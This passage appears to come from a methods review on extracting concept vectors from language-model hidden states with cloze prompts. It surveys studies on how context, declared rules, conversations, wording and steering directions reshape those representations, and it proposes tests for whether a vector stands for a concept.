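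They then looked for a single map that turns the states under one question into the states under the other. They first allowed only a shift, then added rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, then separate scaling along each axis, then any linear mixing of the dimensions (an *affine* map), and finally tried a small neural network. They fitted each map on some of the stories and tested it on the rest.

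The shift explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Linear mixing explained the next largest share, and the neural network added little. The total change, measured as the squared difference between the two sets of states, grew from at most about 1% of the states' squared length in early layers to between 10% and 100% at the top. The change was largest when one of the questions was unrelated to the text, such as "What is the capital of France?"

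A small share of the change can still matter a lot. In the top layers, the states grouped the texts by the property the question was about, such as emotion. Neither a shift nor a rotation can produce this regrouping, because both keep the distances between states in the same order. Of the linear maps, only the affine one came close to reproducing the new arrangement.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte used activation patching to test what each part of the map does. In one test, they gave LLaVA-OneVision a photograph with the question about the capital of France, then replaced its last-token state with a mapped one meant to match the state for "How many people are in this image?". When the map was only a shift, the model answered "two" in the published examples, whatever the picture showed. When the map also included a rotation or linear mixing, the number varied with the picture and mostly matched the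 model's answer when they patched in the real state for the counting question. The shift seems to have determined the kind of answer, and the rest of the map its content.

Rewording a question had little effect, which is encouraging for cloze prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a map fitted with a paraphrase of the emotion question worked nearly as well for the original wording, except in the earliest layers. However, this score depends mostly on the shift, so it could hide small differences in the arrangement.

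### Relevant, irrelevant and random prompts

A question about emotion may not make emotion easier to classify, even if it regroups stories by emotion. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) found that prompts describing a task did not consistently improve classification on that task. They put texts from eight datasets into 26 templates. Twenty described one of four tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting toxic comments. Five contained random words, and one was the text alone. They averaged the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 over the tokens of each prompt and trained linear classifiers on these averages.

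A prompt for the right task sometimes helped, but so did prompts for other tasks and even random words. A second measure, which scores how well clusters of vectors match the correct labels, gave similar results. For film reviews in BERT's second-to-last layer, the score was 88.72 with sentiment prompts, 88.71 with topic prompts, 88.66 with random words and 88.36 with no prompt.

These findings may be compatible with those of Cheng and Kriegeskorte. The models are much smaller and have no training in following instructions, and averaging over all tokens weakens anything distinctive about the last token. The measures also differ. In the animal example, a linear classifier can separate water animals from land animals both before and after the stretch, even though SHARK's nearest neighbour changes. A context can therefore rearrange concepts without making any property easier or harder to classify.

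Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also tested what happens when the instruction only shifts the text's vector. They computed separate vectors for the text and the instruction and averaged them, so the instruction could not affect how the model processed the text. On toxic comments, using BERT's last layer, the classifier then scored between 60.47 and 60.49 with every kind of prompt. This is expected, because a linear classifier can compensate for a shift. Any effect of the prompt on classification in the normal runs therefore came from attention between the prompt and the text.

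### Declaring a new order of the weekdays

A context can also contradict what the model has learned. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, gave models a prompt that announced a redefined calendar, listed the seven days in a scrambled order, and wrote out the full cycle back to the first day. A query followed, such as which day comes one step after Monday. Combining six wordings of the query with step counts from one to six gave 36 queries for each day of the week.

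They took the last-token state before the model's answer at about 75% of its depth, averaged it over the queries for each day, and mean-centred the seven averages. They then used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with two tables of the number of steps between days, one for the declared ring and one for the normal week. If the declared order puts Wednesday next to Monday, the two days are 1 step apart in the first table and 2 in the second.

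In Gemma-31B, the correlation was +0.87 with the declared order and −0.03 with the normal one, averaged over ten scrambled orders. The results for months (+0.81 and +0.05) and clock hours (+0.82 and −0.05) were similar. Without a rule, the correlation with the normal order was about 0.6 to 0.8 for all three. The declared order had therefore replaced the normal one in these states. In a related test, a redefined keyboard layout replaced the usual positions of nine letters.

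David and Fomin checked several other explanations:

- **A fixed arrangement with new labels.** With the normal week in the prompt, the states correlated at +0.87 with the normal order and −0.10 with the scrambled one. With the scrambled order in the prompt, the figures were −0.04 and +0.84. The same seven words had clearly changed places.
- **Another order that fits better.** Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven days, none fitted better than the declared one. Fourteen fitted equally well, but nearly all of these were the same ring read backwards or from a different starting day.
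- **Chance.** They shuffled the labels of the states 2,000 times for each order. All ten orders passed this test, with p-values of at most 0.008 for the weekdays in both Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B.
- **Position in the list.** The first and last days of a list are far apart in the text. When the prompt didn't connect them, the distance between their states in Gemma-31B was 2.09 times that of typical neighbours. It fell to 1.09 times when the prompt stated that the last day leads back to the first, but stayed at 2.19 when the prompt only mentioned the two together.

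The query itself could also have produced the ring. If the model counts imprecisely, it may represent the answer as a mixture of neighbouring days, which would make the states for those days similar. However, the correlation was still about 0.7 with one-step queries alone, which Gemma-31B answered without errors.

The query affected the size of the gap between the two correlations. The gap was 0.90 for the standard queries, but 0.52 when the prompt only mentioned a day and 0.46 when it put the day in a short story. The gap was also smaller (0.58) when the model could reason before answering instead of having to give only the name, so even an instruction after the query can change how clearly the arrangement appears.

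These are naming prompts, because the query contains the day and the answer is usually a different day. They show that context can rearrange last-token states, but they don't measure how much context would change the state before a gap that MONDAY should fill.

### The day's own token and the end of the sentence

David and Fomin also tracked the states of Gemma-31B through the query, from the day's token to the end of the sentence. The states still followed the normal week at the day's token, but followed the declared order further on. The rule declaring that order comes before the query, so attention could already have brought it into the state at the day's token.

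The choice of token can therefore reverse the conclusion. A researcher who extracts the states at the words themselves, as is common with naming prompts, would find that the normal week remains despite the new rule, but the last-token states from the same run would show that the rule had replaced it.

### From a ring to a tree

A model could represent a new order of the days by moving them around a ring it has already learned. David and Fomin tested whether context can also change the kind of arrangement. They wrote rules for a family tree, such as "P is the parent of A and B", and applied them to nouns with no natural hierarchy, such as "apple", "river" and "chair".

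The states grouped the nouns by level. With two levels below the root, their correlation with a table of differences in level was +0.92 in Gemma-31B and +0.89 in Qwen-27B. With four levels below the root, which requires 31 nouns, the correlations were +0.73 and +0.63. The same seven weekdays formed a ring under one rule and levels under another, and the correlation for each arrangement was about 0.7 in both models.

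This arrangement only loosely resembles a tree. Parents and children were the pairs farthest apart, whereas in a real tree they are neighbours. Within the lowest level, nouns with a recent common ancestor were closer together, but part of this closeness disappeared when the rules no longer listed siblings side by side. The grouping by level did not depend on siblings being listed together, but some of it may arise because nouns on the lowest level appear in the rules only as children, while those on the middle levels also appear as parents.

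The experiment with the 31-noun tree also shows how large a shared shift can be. David and Fomin used 36 types of query in Gemma-31B and found that the query accounted for 97% of the variance in the positions of the nouns' states, because each query moved the whole tree to a different place. After they moved the 36 versions to a common centre, the arrangements from individual queries had a correlation of 0.70 with the average arrangement, so the shape was only partly stable. A noun's position typically varied between queries by 0.75 times the distance between a parent and a child in the tree.

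Because the shift is this large, the same queries must be used for every concept. Subtracting each query's mean removes the shift, as it does for templates, but each noun's position relative to that mean still varies from query to query, so averaging over many queries is still necessary.

### What the patching test adds

David and Fomin next tested whether the model uses the declared order when it answers. They replaced the hidden state at the queried day's token with the state for another day from the same context. If the query is about Monday and the new state comes from Friday, a model that uses the declared order should name the day after Friday in that order.

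Gemma-31B did this in all cases at the best layers. In a prompt with the normal week, the same kind of patch led to the next day of the normal week, and the other order's answer appeared only at the chance rate of one in seven. A random vector of the same length had no effect beyond chance, and patching the neighbouring token worked only in the earliest layers.

David and Fomin conclude that the model uses the map set by the context, but their test supports only the narrower claim that the model reads which day the query is about and applies the declared order to it. Writing "Friday" instead of "Monday" in the query should change the answer in the same way as the patch. The patch doesn't directly change the ring in the last-token states, so it can't show that the answer depends on that ring. David and Fomin acknowledge part of this when they say the test doesn't identify which directions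 in the state carry the effect.

The results from the smaller models are another reason for caution. The table shows patching success for weekdays at the best layer for each case.

| Model | RSA, declared order | RSA, normal order | Patch works under the new rule | Patch works in the normal week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
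| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | 73% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.08 | – | – | – |

In Qwen-9B, the states mostly followed the normal order of the week, yet after a patch the model answered correctly for the declared order in 89% of cases. A model can apparently follow a rule without arranging its averaged last-token states to match that rule.

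The largest model in each family did best, but size isn't the only factor. Gemma-E2B followed the declared order much more closely than the larger Qwen-9B, and Qwen-9B did worse on weekdays than Qwen-4B. In the smaller models, the patches worked only in early layers. So if context has no effect on the arrangement in one model, it may still have one in another.

### Examples instead of a stated rule

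Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that the usual order of the days of the week largely persists in a model's representations when the context conflicts with it. They placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid or a ring and gave the model long sequences in which each step leads to a neighbouring word, or pairs of neighbours from the ring. These contexts contain no rule, so to continue them the model has to infer which words are neighbours.

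The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the hidden states at each word's own tokens over the most recent 50 tokens. With enough context, these averages formed the grid or ring. In one case, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring at layer 26, as the examples in the context required.

To measure this change, they used the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the states of all neighbouring words:

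E = sum of ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² over all pairs of neighbours i and j

The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, which suggests that the arrangement forms before the model can fully use it.

Park and colleagues also changed the arrangement by moving a word's state along the first two principal components to another word's position. On the ring, the model's next word was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. With three components, the figure rose to 77%. This tests the role of the arrangement more directly than swapping one day's whole state for another's, though they call their test preliminary.

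They then arranged the weekdays on a ring in scrambled order. In layer 21, the normal week still formed a ring in the first two principal components, where the states varied most, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's answers nevertheless shifted from the normal order to the new one as the number of examples grew. Here too, the most prominent arrangement in the states did not determine the answers.

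David and Fomin suggest two reasons why the normal order of the week persisted in this study but not in theirs. Their prompts stated a rule instead of giving examples, and they extracted the states from the end of the prompt. But the two studies also used different models and measures.

| | Park and colleagues | David and Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new order | pairs of neighbouring days | a rule, with the full cycle written out |
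| Token | the days' own tokens | the last token of the prompt |
| Main models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B |
| Measure | principal components | RSA on the full states |
| More prominent order | normal | declared |

The evidence is strongest for the choice of token. In David and Fomin's experiment, the normal week was still present at the day's token and was replaced only later in the sentence. In the sequences of Park and colleagues, the state at "Monday" contains the identity of the word and often also information for predicting a neighbouring day. The normal ring may come from the word and the new one from the prediction. David and Fomin's prompts end with a token that is not a weekday, so the word at that position does not contribute a normal ring.

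The model could also explain much of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B, which Park and colleagues mainly used, reached only +0.08 under David and Fomin's rule. That alone means the stated rule can't be credited with their result.

The choice of measure probably matters less. Principal components show where the variation is largest, so they can miss a weaker arrangement that exists alongside a stronger one. But RSA on David and Fomin's full states found almost no trace of the normal week, so the difference in measure alone doesn't explain their result.

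The contrast between a rule and examples is the least certain explanation, because David and Fomin's standard prompt lists the full cycle, which is itself an example of the order. A researcher could separate the explanations by giving the same large model both kinds of context and extracting the states at both positions.

Models may also have trouble applying a structure later, after learning it from examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) uses the same task with sequences of words but adds an instruction between the sequence and the test. The models had difficulty using what they had learned several tokens later. So if a cloze prompt follows a long list of examples, a researcher can't assume that the structure found at the words in the list will also appear at the gap.

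### Factuality and ethics during a conversation

Ordinary conversation can have similar effects even when no one states a new rule. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, added each answer in turn, and extracted the hidden state at the token "Yes" or "No". They trained a linear classifier on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction from false to true answers. They found a direction for ethics in the same way.

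For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score and added up the differences. If w is the direction, the difference for one question is

w · h(right answer) − w · h(wrong answer)

A context that shifts both states equally doesn't change this margin. If the margin becomes negative, the context has shifted the states unequally, enough to reverse the order of the two answers along the direction.

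A user's declaration that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples with reversed answers, was enough to make the margins for both factuality and ethics negative. The direction may therefore have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To reduce this problem, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training data and looked for a factuality direction that worked in both contexts.

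They then replayed two conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The table compares the new direction with the model's own answers.

| Questions | Margin after the conversation | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | roughly stable | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
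| Consciousness | became negative | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | became negative | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra questions are the clearer test because whether a model has experiences is disputed. In both conversations, the margin became negative for the same questions that the model now mostly answered wrongly. So even the improved direction may have followed the expected answer more than the truth. Training on opposite day rules out one way of reversing the answers, but not all the others.

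Lampinen and colleagues think the model's states adapt to the role it is playing. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science fiction stories about similar topics had a much weaker effect, even though the model had supposedly written them. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly reversed the change but didn't make the margin positive again.

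The conversation about consciousness also moved all answers somewhat towards the false side. Subtracting the mean could remove this general shift, but not the reversal, which affected only the questions related to the topic. By analogy, a conversation about astrology might change the state for MOON but not the state for BREAD.

These changes were somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change. Qwen3 14B's margins also reversed on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues could not test Qwen3 14B on the conversations because it answered too many of the consciousness questions incorrectly even without a conversation.

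The states at "Yes" and "No" contain an answer the model has already received, unlike a state before a gap. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a direction taken from the token before the answer, which is closer to a cloze prompt. Without a conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to say "No" to the chakra questions, but its effect on the consciousness questions stayed much the same. A concept vector that steers well in one context therefore needs retesting in another.

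### Concepts that come and go in a story

Some of the effect of earlier text fades quickly. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tracked four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) through stories. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of seven models, using thousands of pairs of short texts for each concept, all written by a language model. The two texts in a pair have similar sentence structures, but only one expresses the concept.

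They then applied the classifiers to 50 longer stories per concept. Each 32-sentence story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, separated by two connecting sentences. Only the connecting sentences express the concept. The classifiers ran after every word, using either the state at the latest token or the average of all states up to that point.

In layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the output for ambition based on the latest token, averaged over the 50 stories, rose above 0.5 in the connecting sentences and fell again afterwards. Individual stories may be less regular. The pattern disappeared with the running average, because two sentences have little influence on an average over a long story.

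On the short texts, by contrast, averaging over all tokens worked better in most layers than using the last token. Averaging the starting vectors, before any layer had processed the text, gave 87% accuracy for ambition, so individual words were often enough to identify the concept. The best way to extract a state can therefore depend on how much text surrounds the concept.

An ambitious character in the first paragraph of a story doesn't seem to leave a lasting trace that this classifier can detect, but a redefined calendar still affects the state at the end of a later query. A likely reason is that the query can't be answered without the calendar, while the story's next sentence makes sense without the ambition. If so, the distance between the context and the gap matters less than whether the context changes what should fill the gap. But the classifier detects only whether the recent text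 expresses ambition, so the earlier paragraph may have left other traces.

### What to hold constant around a cloze prompt

In the main set of prompts, only the description should differ between concepts. Some other parts of the context are also worth varying, as long as each change applies to all concepts.

| Part of the context | In the main prompts | As a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Question or instruction | the same for every concept | a rewording, then a question about a different property |
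| Earlier text | none, or the same text | an unrelated passage, then a related one of the same length |
| Facts about the concepts | none beyond the description | a statement that contradicts ordinary knowledge |
| Role of the model | the same neutral role | a character with unusual beliefs |
| Words after the description | the same ending | another ending for every concept |
| Token and layer | the last token, at one layer chosen in advance | earlier tokens and other layers |

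An unrelated passage is an important control because any added text is likely to change the extracted states. If a passage about astronomy changes the distance between MOON and PLANET, the researcher needs to know whether a passage about cooking changes it as much.

Three comparisons separate the possible effects of a new context. Suppose that a researcher has vectors for the same 300 concepts with and without an added instruction:

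1. **Compare the two means.** The distance between them shows how far the concepts moved together.
2. **Subtract each context's own mean and run RSA.** A high correlation means that the concepts kept most of their relations.
3. **Compare each concept with itself.** After the same subtraction, the cosine between the two vectors for MOON shows whether they can replace each other.

After a pure shift, the RSA correlation and the cosines are both high. After a rotation, only the RSA correlation is high, so each set of vectors is usable by itself, but the researcher shouldn't mix the two. If both measures are low, the instruction may have rearranged the concepts, or the vectors may be noisy. Comparing two sets of descriptions within one context, as with the farm prompts for CHICKEN, shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

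A high correlation over all 300 concepts can hide a large change in a few of them. In the conversations, the general questions hardly changed, while those about the topic reversed. Researchers should therefore report results separately for concepts that the context mentions or is clearly about.

It's also necessary to check what the model writes in the gap in each context. If an instruction to answer as a medieval astronomer makes the model complete a prompt for EARTH with "sun", the new state doesn't show how the instruction changed EARTH, because the prompt now calls for another concept. If the added text names the target concepts, as a redefined calendar does, the prompt no longer withholds their names.

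## Testing whether the vector stands for the concept

A vector made from cloze prompts for MOON may represent the concept, but it may also represent the word "moon", the template, or words the descriptions share. No single test rules out all three alternatives. The table lists six tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | A pass rules out | A pass could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes the prompts correctly | prompts that bring out another concept | a vector from a layer without the concept |
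| States from an unseen template match the right vector | dependence on one template | shared words, or the next token |
| The score collapses when the labels are shuffled | chance, or a lucky choice of layer | shared words, or the next token |
| Same concept in other words beats other concept in the same words | shared words | the next token |
| Adding the vector makes the model write about the concept | information that the model doesn't use | an effect on the word alone |
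| Swapping the vector into a different prompt changes the answer to match | an effect limited to one word or format | associations between the two answers |

### Completion, retrieval and shuffled labels

A prompt is included only if the model completes it correctly, but a correct completion is weak evidence that the vector stands for the concept. In Llama 2 7B, the last-token state didn't determine the concept until about layer 16, so a vector from layer 10 could contain nothing about MOON even if the model then writes "moon".

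The retrieval test counts how often a state from an unused template is closest to the right concept's vector. With 50 concepts, guessing would be right 2% of the time. The score depends heavily on which concepts are included, since almost any vector can separate MOON from BREAD. The list needs concepts similar to MOON, such as SUN and PLANET.

To estimate the score expected by chance, the researcher shuffles the concept labels within each template and repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. If retrieval is right 6% of the time with shuffled labels, rather than the 2% expected from guessing, the extra four points come from picking the best of many layers, and the real score is inflated by a similar amount.

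Shuffling doesn't control for wording, though, because it breaks both the link between MOON and its vector and the link between MOON and the words in its descriptions. If every description of MOON contains "sky" and every description of BREAD contains "oven", a program that only counts words will pass both the retrieval test and the shuffling test.

### Shared words and shared meaning

The next test needs prompts in which wording and meaning point to different answers. For MOON, they could be:

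- **Anchor:** "The round object that lights up the night sky is the"
- **Paraphrase:** "Earth's natural satellite is the"
- **Distractor:** "The round object that lights up the daytime sky is the"

The distractor differs from the anchor by only one word but calls for a different concept, SUN. The paraphrase calls for the same concept as the anchor without sharing any important words with it. If the anchor's state is closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's, it reflects the prompt's wording more than its meaning.

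In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran this test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. They also included two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A triplet counted as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. If distances were random, a third of triplets would succeed on average.

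The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact, a collection of facts written as unfinished sentences, supplied 5,000 facts with 25 triplets each. SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 image captions. One caption describes a motorcycle parked inside a building. Its paraphrase rearranges the sentence, and its distractor puts the motorcycle outside.

Errors due to shared wording occurred at all depths, though less often in later layers. Simple classifiers had the most trouble recovering the input words from states about 40% to 60% of the way through the models, and these states also did badly on many tasks that depend on meaning. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but did poorly on captions where only a colour, size or relation had changed.

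This affects tools already in use, such as BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing hidden states. In 64% of cases, the real summary scored no higher than a text that reused the right words but was not a summary.

For cloze prompts, the CounterFact results probably overstate the problem. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase ends in "was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor and distractor end in the same token, but the paraphrase does not. This alone could make the anchor's last-token state closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's. The other subjects in CounterFact were also chosen because they share the same true answer. All three prompts can therefore have the same place as their answer, and a good vector for that place should be similar in all three.

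This may be one reason last-token states did worse than averages over all tokens on CounterFact, while the two were often comparable on the captions. The captions have different answers but no gap, so they don't test the state before a missing word either. Rizwan and colleagues have shown that wording persists in hidden states in general. How much of it persists in the state before a gap is still unknown, but researchers can measure this with triplets like the one for MOON.

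*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used the last three tokens of each sentence and found that paraphrases were dissimilar in early layers and most similar in the central ones. This seems to contradict the weak results in the middle layers, but the baseline was random pairs of sentences, whose similarity was about zero at every layer. A paraphrase can be far more similar to the anchor than a random sentence is, and still less similar than a distractor that repeats nearly all of the anchor's words. The study also found that sentences with matching grammar were similar at almost every layer, so the paraphrase and the distractor should have the same grammatical form where possible.

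The vector can also reflect the word that fills the gap rather than the concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations consistently overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Cloze prompts for the two meanings of "bat" could likewise produce similar states only because the model is about to write the same token. If their vectors stand for concepts, a new description of the animal should match the vector for the animal and not the one for the sports equipment.

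A simple baseline measures how well the description's words alone do on the retrieval test. The researcher averages the input embeddings of the description's tokens and repeats the test with that average. If it does as well as the hidden states, the test is no evidence that the hidden states represent the concept.

### Steering and swapping

A vector can pass all the tests so far even if it captures information that the model never uses. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone and Ettorre compared the direction that best detects a property with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour. One direction separated real entities from invented ones without error from layer 5 onward, but it was nearly at a right angle (about 83°) to the direction that made the model refuse to answer. For output format, however, a single direction both detected the format and changed it.

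A vector that fails to steer may therefore still contain the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, rotating the detection direction by only 15° towards the other direction produced refusals for 73% of the entities in one new category and 60% in another. When steering works, we can test whether the vector stands for more than the word by deleting "moon" from the generated text and checking whether the rest is about tides, craters and orbits. We can also compare the vector with the J-lens direction for "moon", which is designed to make that token more likely.

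Swapping the vector into a different prompt is a stricter test because it predicts a particular answer. Suppose that a model has learned from demonstrations to answer English descriptions with French words, and that the last description is of bread. At the last token, the researcher adds this difference:

v(MOON) − v(BREAD)

Both vectors come from English cloze prompts with the same templates, so the subtraction removes most of what the prompts share, including the language. There are three likely results:

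- **"pain"**, the French word for bread: the swap had no effect.
- **"moon"**: the vector carries the English word.
- **"lune"**, the French word for moon: the vector carries something that the model can express in another language.

Copying the whole last-token state would be less informative, because it would transfer the English output along with the concept. Dumas and colleagues' scoring method also works here. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words for a concept in a language, and excluded pairs of concepts whose words begin with the same token.

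A successful swap doesn't necessarily show how the model uses the vector. In the weekday experiment, for example, patching changed which day the model answered about but didn't test whether the model used the ring of days. Researchers should also check that the swap doesn't change the model's answers to unrelated prompts. When Rizwan and colleagues edited single facts in a model, the top prediction changed for 56.6% of unrelated prompts with similar wording, compared with 49.3% of those with different wording. Swapping a vector for MOON could likewise affect answers to other prompts about the night sky.

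### Function vectors

Much of this approach goes back to Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They looked for a vector that makes a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. A *function vector* represents this task, and neither the word in the question nor the answer. They built it in four steps:

1. Run many prompts with demonstrations of the task and average each attention head's output at the last token.
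2. Run prompts in which the answers of the demonstrations are shuffled, so that they no longer show a consistent task.
3. In these shuffled prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (ten heads in GPT-J).

Todd and colleagues also tested a simpler vector, the average of the last-token states, which is how researchers usually combine cloze prompts. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks when they added each vector at layer 9 of 28. They included only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations.

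| Prompt | Nothing added | Average last-token state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| No demonstrations | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |

The average state worked well when the new prompt still looked like a list of solved examples, but it had little effect when the prompt did not. If a concept vector has the same weakness, testing it only in its original prompt format could miss it.

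The function vectors also worked in different prompts. With 20 other templates, they raised accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% when the answers in the demonstrations were shuffled, and from 6.2% to 40.0% when there were no demonstrations. The vector for opposites worked in ordinary sentences too. When the prompt was "When I think of the word", followed by a test word and "it usually means", the vector raised the share of cases in which GPT-J gave the opposite from 0.3% to 67.7%. Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors are robust to changes of context.

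### Vectors that stay the same and vectors that drive the answer

A vector can work in many formats without being the same in all of them. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this with English, foreign-language and multiple-choice analogy prompts, which show pairs such as "big" and "small" and then ask for the partner of a new word. The function vectors from multiple-choice prompts resembled each other across tasks, but hardly resembled those from open questions for the same task.

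Opiełka and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), with a reference table of which prompts share a relation, to find attention heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format. They added up the outputs of the three best heads and called the sum a concept vector, a narrower use of the term than usual. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

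Sometimes these heads represented the right relation even though the model's answer was wrong. A study that drops every wrong completion would miss such cases. The method failed to find a stable vector for "previous" or "next". Instead, the vectors grouped by familiar list, such as weekdays or the alphabet, and by format. So a method that works for one kind of concept needs a separate test on another.

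In the follow-up study, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that the heads that are most stable across formats are mostly not the ones that most affect the output. They used seven relations in three formats, with 50 prompts for each combination, in two Llama and two Qwen models. They ranked all heads once by stability and once by effect on the answer. The two top-five lists had no heads in common in any model, and the top-20 lists shared between zero and four.

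Patching within one format may favour heads that are specific to that format, so they also copied outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. Between one and four of the top five heads were again function-vector heads, and none of the top five were among the five most stable heads.

They also steered the model with both kinds of vector. The prompts mixed pairs of opposites with pairs of English words and their French translations, and the model would normally continue with a translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability for "salty" when they added a vector for "opposite".

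| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Vector from the stable heads |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | "su", which begins the French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried over the language or layout of its source prompts. The vector from the stable heads produced the same answer each time but had little effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that this second vector can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't introduce one.

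They chose these heads for their stability, so some of the stability follows from the method. The steering result is better evidence because its prompts were new. Both studies are about relations such as "opposite of", which correspond more closely to a cloze prompt's template than to MOON. Objects such as MOON may behave differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends function vectors from demonstrations to other kinds of task prompt. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it shows that different ways of prompting lead to different representations of the task.

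A last-token state includes the outputs of all the attention heads, so states for MOON from six templates could agree mainly in parts that hardly affect the answer, while the parts that produce "moon" differ between templates. Retrieval and swapping therefore have to use the same vector at the same layer. A study that retrieves concepts with one vector and steers with another hasn't shown that either vector can do both.

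### Whether one direction works in every context

The most direct challenge to a single vector per concept comes from Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They studied 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For a small push along a direction, they show that

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- **Capacity** is how much the push changes the model's output at all.
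- **Responsiveness** is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It is low if the concept's words are very unlikely, and also if they are already almost certain.
- **Alignment** is how well the change in output favours the concept's words over others.

In one example, the prompt says that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. A vector for green has an alignment of 0.14 when added at the last token and 0.88 when added at the earlier word "green". The model is less sensitive to changes at the earlier word, but the total effect on the answer is 3.2 times as large there.

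Shafran and Geva then used 16,000 web texts to test the effect of adding averaged concept vectors. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's vector could make that concept less likely.

They also calculated the direction that best promotes each concept at particular points in eight neutral texts. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2. A direction taken from another context achieved only about 10% to 40% of the local best direction's alignment, and less than 10% in the early layers.

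One interpretation of these results is that the model has no single vector for MOON. If it used one direction for the concept everywhere, the best direction in one text should work nearly as well in others. Under this interpretation, an averaged vector would be a compromise between many local directions rather than a direction the model uses. The cases where a vector suppresses its own concept fit this interpretation particularly well.

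On the other reading, the local directions contain a common part along with much that is specific to each text. The optimisation uses anything that makes the concept's words more likely at that point, including features of the sentence that have nothing to do with the concept. Averaging would remove most of these. For illustration, suppose that the best directions in many contexts all have length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.2 with each other. The average of many such directions has a squared length of about 0.2, and its dot product with each one is also about 0.2. Its cosine with each is therefore

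0.2 / √0.2 = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

The average thus fits every context more than twice as well as a direction from another context does. This calculation is not from the paper, and it compares directions, not their effects on the output. In experiments, averaged vectors had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and were often about as good for steering as *causal probes*, classifiers that Shafran and Geva restricted to directions with high capacity.

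The way they defined a concept's words could exaggerate the differences between contexts. They counted every token that appeared in sentences written to express the concept but in none of the neutral sentences. With only 243 neutral sentences for training, many ordinary words must have met this condition by chance, and the best direction may promote different ones in different texts. The eight texts were also neutral, whereas a cloze prompt makes its concept likely from the start.

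There is strong evidence that no single vector promotes MOON equally well in every context. The evidence is much weaker against a vector that identifies MOON in the states before different gaps, and cloze prompts are usually used to find this kind of vector. To decide between the two readings, a researcher could average the best directions from half of the contexts and measure the average's alignment in the other half. If the average aligns no better than a direction from one other context, the first reading is right.

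### A test plan for 50 concepts and six templates

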